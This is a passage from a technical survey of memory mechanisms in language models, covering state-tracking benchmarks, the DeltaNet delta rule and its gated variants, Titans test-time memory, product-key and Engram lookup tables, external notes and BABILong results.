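Newer models handle plain overwriting much better. With 256 old values in the prompt, GPT-4o answered with an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini made no mistakes. But Guo and colleagues also wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, with each operation depending on earlier ones. When asked what a slot held at the end, GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 9 of 40 logs and Claude Opus 4.8 on 18. Another nine of Claude's responses were cut off at the length limit. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when they received the final state instead of the log.

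After a plain overwrite, the latest entry contains the whole answer, but after "add 5 to x" or "swap x and y", no single entry does, so the model has to work through the history. The end-to-end memory network had the same trouble with agents that moved around a grid.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tests how well models track variables through different kinds of updates. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna all did well when each update stated a new value. When updates changed a variable relative to its old value or swapped two variables, their accuracy fell to chance on inputs between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens long.

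The same study trained small networks of 275 million parameters each on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers learned plain overwriting at the training lengths, and the better of two versions kept working up to about ten times those lengths. They never fully learned swaps, even at the training lengths. Recurrent networks with a fixed-size writable state handled plain overwriting perfectly at every length tested. They also learned swaps at the training lengths, and the best version stayed accurate up to roughly ten times those lengths.

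## Writable and lookup memories in current large models

Several kinds of memory now supplement or partly replace the key-value cache in language models. The table compares them with the differentiable neural computer.

| Design | Contents | Time of writing | Way of finding an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable neural computer | Vectors in separate locations | Any step at which the controller opens the write gate | Similar content, or order of writing |
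| DeltaNet family | Links between keys and values, summed in one matrix | Every token | Multiplying the matrix by a query |
| Titans | Links between keys and values, held in the weights of a small network | Every token or block of tokens | Passing a query through the small network |
| Lookup tables | Vectors learned in training | Training only | Best-matching keys, or the last few tokens |
| Documents and notes | Text outside the network | Whenever a program or a model saves something | A search or a file name |

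Lookup tables are not external memories in the strict sense, because they consist of weights. The memories of DeltaNet and Titans don't qualify either, because enlarging them requires adding weights.

### A matrix rewritten at every token

DeltaNet builds on linear attention, a form of attention without the softmax. Without it, a layer doesn't have to keep each key and value separately. It can add them all into one matrix of fixed size, called the state. A later token reads the state with its query q:

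o = Σ q(i) S(i)

where S(i) is row i of the state. This is the Neural Turing Machine's read formula, with rows as locations and the query's entries in place of the weighting, although these entries can be negative and don't have to add up to 1.

Plain linear attention only adds to the state, so a new value for a key joins the old value instead of replacing it. DeltaNet uses the delta rule, which first reads what the state currently returns for the new key k and then writes only the difference between that and the new value v:

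r = Σ k(i) S(i)

S(i) ← S(i) + β k(i) (v − r)

The layer scales every key to length 1 and computes a number β between 0 and 1 from the current token. When β is 1, the updated state returns exactly v for this key, and when β is 0, the state does not change.

Suppose the key for x is (1, 0), the key for y is (0, 1), and each value is a single number. The state then has two rows of one number each. The text sets x to 4 and y to 7, then changes x to 2.

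| | State | Value read for x | Value read for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | (4, 7) | 4 | 7 |
| After adding 2 | (6, 7) | 6 | 7 |
| After the delta rule, β = 1 | (2, 7) | 2 | 7 |
| After the delta rule, β = 0.5 | (3, 7) | 3 | 7 |

Multiplying out the second formula shows the likeness to the Neural Turing Machine's erase-and-add write:

S(i) ← S(i) − β k(i) r + β k(i) v

The middle term erases and the last term adds. If the key has a 1 for one row and 0 for the others, that row becomes (1 − β) S(i) + β v, just as it would after a Neural Turing Machine wrote to a single location. The two rules differ when the key involves several rows. A Neural Turing Machine partly erases each location separately, so a write spread over several locations leaves some of the old value behind. The delta rule subtracts the mixture that the key retrieves, so it can replace the old value completely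 even when that value is spread over every row.

Storing y in the example leaves x unchanged because the two keys are at right angles. If the key for y were (0.6, 0.8), storing y = 7 after x = 4 would change the state to (6.76, 3.68), and x would then read as 6.76 instead of 4. Keys of 128 numbers allow at most 128 directions at right angles to one another, so the associations in a long text have to overlap. The differentiable neural computer looks for an unused location before it writes a new item. A DeltaNet state has no unused locations, and it doesn't record the order in which items were written.

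### Separate gates for erasing and adding

Later members of the family give the model more control over what it forgets. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole state by a number between 0 and 1 before each write, which clears out old material even if no new value replaces it. Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate number for each row.

In both, β still determines how much to erase and how much to add. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) splits β into an erase gate with a value for each entry of the key and a write gate with a value for each entry of the new content. This brings the family closer to the Neural Turing Machine, which also has separate vectors for erasing and adding, though its erase vector selects entries of the stored content rather than the key.

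These layers can be trained efficiently because, as *SDG* (2026) points out, their gates depend on the current token and not directly on the state. Each update multiplies the state by one known matrix and adds another, so training can process blocks of tokens in parallel, using the same principle as a parallel scan. A differentiable neural computer can't do this because its writes depend on its earlier reads. In a model with many of these gated layers, reads in one layer can still influence the gates in the layers above. As a compromise, *SDG* also proposes letting the gates depend on the state only at the boundaries between blocks.

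To test whether erasing matters, Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens, one with the delta rule and one that only added to a fading state. Both models had the same number of gates and the same state size.

| Test | With the delta rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 15.90 | 16.28 |
| Finding a number in 4,000 tokens | 93.0% | 85.4% |
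| Finding a long random code in 2,000 tokens | 89.8% | 72.1% |
| Finding one of several similar items in 4,000 tokens | 37.8% | 30.9% |

The delta rule barely improved ordinary prediction but helped considerably when many stored items competed. This is better evidence for writable memory than the comparisons between transformers and the older designs, because only the write rule changed.

Gated DeltaNet-2's state is still not a substitute for attention. On questions that required finding information in real documents, Gated DeltaNet-2 alone averaged 29.9%, compared with 38.1% for a transformer trained the same way. A model that combined Gated DeltaNet-2 with attention to the last 2,000 tokens averaged 42.3%. The documents were cut to 2,000 tokens, so the combined model could attend to nearly everything. Its lead over the transformer suggests that the two mechanisms complement each other,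 but doesn't show that the state can replace attention to text outside the window.

The advantage also held in larger models with 31.6 billion parameters and a few layers of full attention. Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 62.7% on tests of knowledge, code, mathematics and common sense, compared with 61.3% for Kimi Delta Attention and 60.1% for Mamba-2, which has a fading state but no delta rule.

Released models already use this kind of memory. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet in three-quarters of its layers and full attention in the rest. Each Gated DeltaNet state is a 128-by-128 matrix, however long the text is. It holds about six times as many numbers as the memory of the Neural Turing Machine that learned to copy in 2014, and the model has many such states. The full-attention layers still need a key-value cache.

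### Titans: a memory that trains while it reads

A matrix can only store a linear relation between keys and values. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, replaced it with a small neural network M, usually with two or more layers, whose weights change while the model reads. To store a key k and a value v, the system trains this small network to return v when it receives k. The error is

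ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

Behrouz and colleagues at Google call the gradient of this error the surprise. If the network already returns the right value, the gradient is zero and nothing changes. A wrong answer, such as 4 when the value is 2, produces a large gradient and a large change. The idea comes from human memory, in which surprising events are easier to remember.

The complete update is

Z ← η Z − θ ∇ℓ

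M ← (1 − α) M + Z

Here M is the small network's weights, ∇ℓ is the gradient, and Z is a running total of recent changes. The model calculates η, θ and α from the current token. It uses θ to set how strongly the token's own surprise counts and η to set how much of the earlier surprise carries over, which is called momentum in ordinary training. Behrouz and colleagues added momentum because the gradient can become very small after a few surprising tokens, so the memory might miss what follows. But the carried-over term continues the changes that earlier tokens began, so it strengthens those associations more than it stores the new token.

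The number α controls forgetting. With α at 0.01, a weight keeps about 37% of its original value after 100 tokens if nothing reinforces it. With α at 1, the system clears the memory. This forgetting applies to the whole network at once, whereas the free gates of the differentiable neural computer release particular locations.

To read from this memory, the model passes a query through the small network, without changing its weights, and uses the output. The associations have no separate locations, so the system can't list them, delete one or follow the order in which it stored them.

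Titans is closely related to DeltaNet. If the small network is a single matrix and there is no momentum, the gradient step is the delta rule, and α acts as Gated DeltaNet's decay. To train in parallel, Titans computes the gradients for a block of tokens from the memory's state at the start of the block. The gradient for each token therefore doesn't depend on writes from earlier tokens in the same block.

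The complete models combine this memory with attention over a limited stretch of text. In the arrangement that works best for long texts, the model splits the text into segments, queries the memory with the current segment and places the results beside that segment, so that attention can use both.

### Results for Titans and attempts to reproduce them

The largest models in the 2025 paper had 760 million parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. On a set of language and common-sense tests, the memory alone averaged 51.5% and the best combinations with attention averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.6% for a transformer, 49.6% for Gated DeltaNet and 51.4% for Gated DeltaNet with attention. The differences were much larger on retrieval. In the hardest of three versions of a test that required finding an item in 16,000 tokens, the Titans memory succeeded 80.6% of the time alone and 95.2% with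 attention, while DeltaNet and Mamba-2 scored zero.

Independent evidence is less favourable. For *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) reimplemented Titans because Google had not published its code. They had to guess several details, such as whether predictions should come from every segment or only the last. They tested their version on three tasks.

| Task and measure | Usual model | Titans | Titans without its memory |
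|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing words, accuracy | 5.58% | 5.51% | 5.23% |
| Predicting the next film a person rates, mean reciprocal rank | 0.445 | 0.437 | 0.342 |

Mean reciprocal rank is 1 when the right film always comes first in the model's list. The memory restored most of the performance lost by dividing the input into segments, but the complete model was no better than an ordinary one that received the input whole. On the third task, forecasting temperatures in electrical transformers, the memory alone had a slightly lower error than two standard methods. All these models were tiny and the word accuracies were very low, so the results show that the mechanism works but are little guide to how it would perform in a large language model.

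Di Nepi and colleagues also froze everything except the memory, which they kept training on new articles. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had hardly changed, and later it got worse. They suggest that the frozen parts could not adapt to a changing memory. The experiment tested lasting learning from a large collection, which is a different task from recalling something earlier in the same text.

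Pan and Behrouz (2026), in *Titan-Llama*, added Titans-style memories to Meta's existing Llama-3.2-1B model. They restricted attention in the first four layers to the current segment, used the memory to supply information from earlier text, and kept full attention in the other layers. They trained only the new parts, about 1% of the parameters, on texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

| Test | Original model | Segments only | Segments with memory |
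|---|---|---|---|
| One item, 16,000 tokens | 100% | 0% | 88.0% |
| One item, 32,000 tokens | 99.3% | 0% | 78.7% |
| Several questions at once, 16,000 tokens | 94.0% | 0% | 70.5% |
| Several questions at once, 32,000 tokens | 83.5% | 0% | 34.5% |

The restriction badly damaged a model that had never trained with it, so the zeros are an easy baseline to beat. The original model is a more informative comparison. The memory recovered most of the lost accuracy at the training length but much less beyond it, especially when the model had to retrieve several things. In return, generating a token took about 31% less time on average. Behrouz also designed Titans, so this is a follow-up rather than an independent replication.

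Other successors change the memory's training signal or capacity. *Memoir* (2026) lists ATLAS, which studies what the memory should optimise, MIRAS, which describes attention and such memories in one framework, and End-to-End Test-Time Training. *Memory Caching* (2026) lets the memory grow with the text by saving its state at intervals, so later tokens can read both the saved copies and the current state. This slows the loss of old information but gives up the fixed size that made these designs efficient. Titans and its successors remain research designs, while some released models use the simpler delta rule.

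### Finding an entry in a table of a million keys

A lookup table holds vectors that the model learned in training. The table can be very large, but the model reads only a few rows per token, so the table adds parameters without adding much computation. This requires a way to find the right rows without comparing the model's query with a million keys for every token.

Product keys avoid most of these comparisons. Lample and colleagues introduced them in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019). The model stores two lists of 1,000 half-keys, and each pair of half-keys, one from each list, stands for one of the million entries. It splits the query q into halves q₁ and q₂, and the score of entry (i, j) is

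score(i, j) = q₁ · a(i) + q₂ · b(j)

where a(i) and b(j) are half-keys from the two lists. To find the 32 best entries, the model:

1. scores q₁ against the first list and keeps the best 32 half-keys
2. scores q₂ against the second list and keeps the best 32
3. adds up the scores of all 1,024 pairs of the half-keys it has kept
4. takes the 32 highest totals and returns a weighted average of their values.

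Instead of a million full-length comparisons, the model makes 2,000 half-length ones, which take about as much work as 1,000 full ones. The search still finds the exact best 32 entries. If a half-key is not among the best 32 in its list, at least 32 others score higher, and each of them would give a higher total with the same partner. An entry that uses this half-key therefore can't be among the best 32.

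Unlike Sparse Access Memory, a product-key table needs no separate index, because the lists provide the structure. However, its entries can't have independent keys, since every entry that uses a(i) shares half of its key with 999 others.

Lample and colleagues found that a 12-layer transformer with a lookup memory predicted text better than a 24-layer one without it, and ran twice as fast. In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), Berges and colleagues at Meta scaled up the approach, adding memory tables of up to 128 billion parameters to models of up to 8 billion. These models outperformed ordinary transformers that used more than twice the computation, with the largest gains on factual questions.

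### Engram: looking up the last few words

DeepSeek's Engram finds its rows without comparing keys. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that much of a text consists of fixed phrases and names. They cite a study in which a language model needed about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person. They think a table could supply such information directly.

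When a model with Engram reaches the word "Wales", the module takes the last two tokens and the last three. It applies a hash function to each group, which turns the tokens into a row number by fixed arithmetic. Different phrases can land on the same row, so the module uses eight hash functions for each group, each with its own table. Two phrases that collide in one table will rarely collide in the others. The module joins the 16 rows into one vector e and calculates

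g = σ(h · W₁e / √d)

where h is the token's current vector, d is its length, W₁ is a matrix of trained weights, and the module normalises h and W₁e before comparing them. It multiplies a second projection of e by the gate g and adds the result to the token's vector. The rows depend only on the last few tokens, but the gate depends on the wider context and can shut out a row that doesn't fit.

Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, 3.8 billion of them active for any token. One was a standard mixture of experts, a transformer that uses only a few of its many alternative subnetworks for each token. In the other, they removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer and used the freed parameters for an Engram table with 5.7 billion parameters. They trained both on the same 262 billion tokens.

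| Test | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA, facts about obscure subjects | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| BBH, varied reasoning | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| HumanEval, programming | 37.8% | 40.8% |

Surprisingly, the table improved reasoning more than factual recall. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the early layers no longer have to recognise phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning. In support, they found that the vectors in layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled those in about layer 12 of the model without it. The table also seemed to free attention for distant text. After both models had extra training on long inputs, the model with the table was 97.0% accurate at finding the answers to several questions in 32,000 tokens, compared with 84.2% for the model without it.

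When total model size is fixed, a larger lookup table does not always reduce error. In smaller models, error was lowest when the table received 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters and the experts received the rest.

When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in a trained model, the model kept 29% of its original score on TriviaQA but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. They conclude that the table is the main store of factual knowledge. But a model trained without a table had learned nearly as many facts, which suggests that the table mostly changed where the facts were stored.

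### Lookup tables in released models

DeepSeek (2026) built Engram into DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram tables. The model looks up rows for the last two, three and four tokens at two of its 40 layers. Its 48 tables have about 16 million rows each, for a total of roughly 770 million rows of 256 numbers. The differentiable neural computers of 2016 had at most 512 memory locations.

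Such a table doesn't have to fit on the graphics processors. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the system can fetch the rows from the computer's ordinary memory while the earlier layers are still running. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, adding a table of 100 billion parameters this way slowed a model by at most 2.8%. A product-key memory can't fetch its rows early because its query comes from the layer below, and neither can a differentiable neural computer.

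Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, have since tested the released model in *Let the Gate Decide*. When they set its tables to zero, its PopQA score fell by 36.8 percentage points from about 52%. The answers were still well formed but gave the wrong facts. For the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate's value was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers", so the model drew on the table mainly for the rare name. When they compressed the tables to about one bit per number, the model named Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess. This compression lowered the score by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 on the most popular.

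Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar table just before a Gated DeltaNet layer, so it combines knowledge fixed in training with a state that changes at every token. *NGM* (2026) names LongCat-Flash-Lite as another model with learned lookups. It proposes building phrase vectors from a model's existing word vectors, without further training.

None of these tables changes during use. If a user tells the model that a fact is out of date, the correction is held in the key-value cache or a DeltaNet state, but the table row stays the same until someone retrains the model. The differentiable neural computer, by contrast, started each episode with an empty memory.

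### Documents and notes outside the network

Many systems keep information entirely outside the model. In document retrieval, a program searches a collection for passages that match a question and inserts them into the prompt. An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, can also save notes to a file and open them later. These stores can grow without any change to the model, and people can read and correct them. Usually no gradient passes through reading and writing, because these operations are discrete: the program either fetches a passage or doesn't. Engineers therefore train the search separately, or reward the model for the final result, much as Zaremba and Sutskever trained their memory's heads by REINFORCE. But the store returns exactly what it holds. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) compared such a store with a small Titans memory on sets of 10 to 50 facts. Both stored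 every fact, but when asked to complete the facts, the store completed all of them and the Titans memory only 0% to 40%. The paper was testing its own proposed store against a very small Titans memory, so the result is weak evidence about larger Titans memories.

### bAbI facts hidden in long texts

BABILong (Kuratov et al., 2024) tests several of these approaches on the same problem. It scatters the sentences of bAbI's short stories through long passages from books. A model has to find the few relevant sentences and combine them as in the original tasks.

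Kuratov and colleagues found that language models of the time made effective use of only 10% to 20% of the text they could accept. With retrieval, models answered about 60% of the questions that needed one fact, regardless of the text's length. Questions that need several facts are harder to answer with a single search, which is why memory networks used hops.

The best results came from a recurrent memory transformer trained on the task. This design splits a text into segments and adds a few extra vectors, called memory tokens, to each one. The transformer updates these vectors as it processes each segment and passes them to the next, so they carry information forward like the state of a recurrent network. The model still worked on texts of up to 50 million tokens. It must select what to store before it receives the question, but it learns from training on bAbI stories which sentences are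 likely to matter.

Behrouz and colleagues reported that Titans did better still. They argue that this is because the recurrent memory transformer compresses the past into 16 vectors, while Titans can store it across the weights of a network. Their fine-tuned model also beat GPT-4 and a retrieval-augmented Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 70 times as many parameters. This comparison favours Titans because the large models had not trained on the task, and newer models have far surpassed these 2024 ones. In a separate test without fine-tuning on the task, Titans again scored higher than GPT-4.

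Comparisons between versions of Titans are more useful, because they differ in one part at a time.

| Version | Accuracy on BABILong |
|---|---|
| Memory with attention, in the best arrangement | 97.95% |
| Memory alone | 92.68% |
| Memory alone, without momentum | 87.12% |
| Memory alone, without forgetting | 85.60% |
| Memory alone, with a single matrix instead of a deeper network | 85.34% |

Forgetting made a difference of about seven percentage points, even though nothing in the irrelevant text had to be replaced. In a fixed-size memory, removing filler leaves more room for the few sentences that matter.
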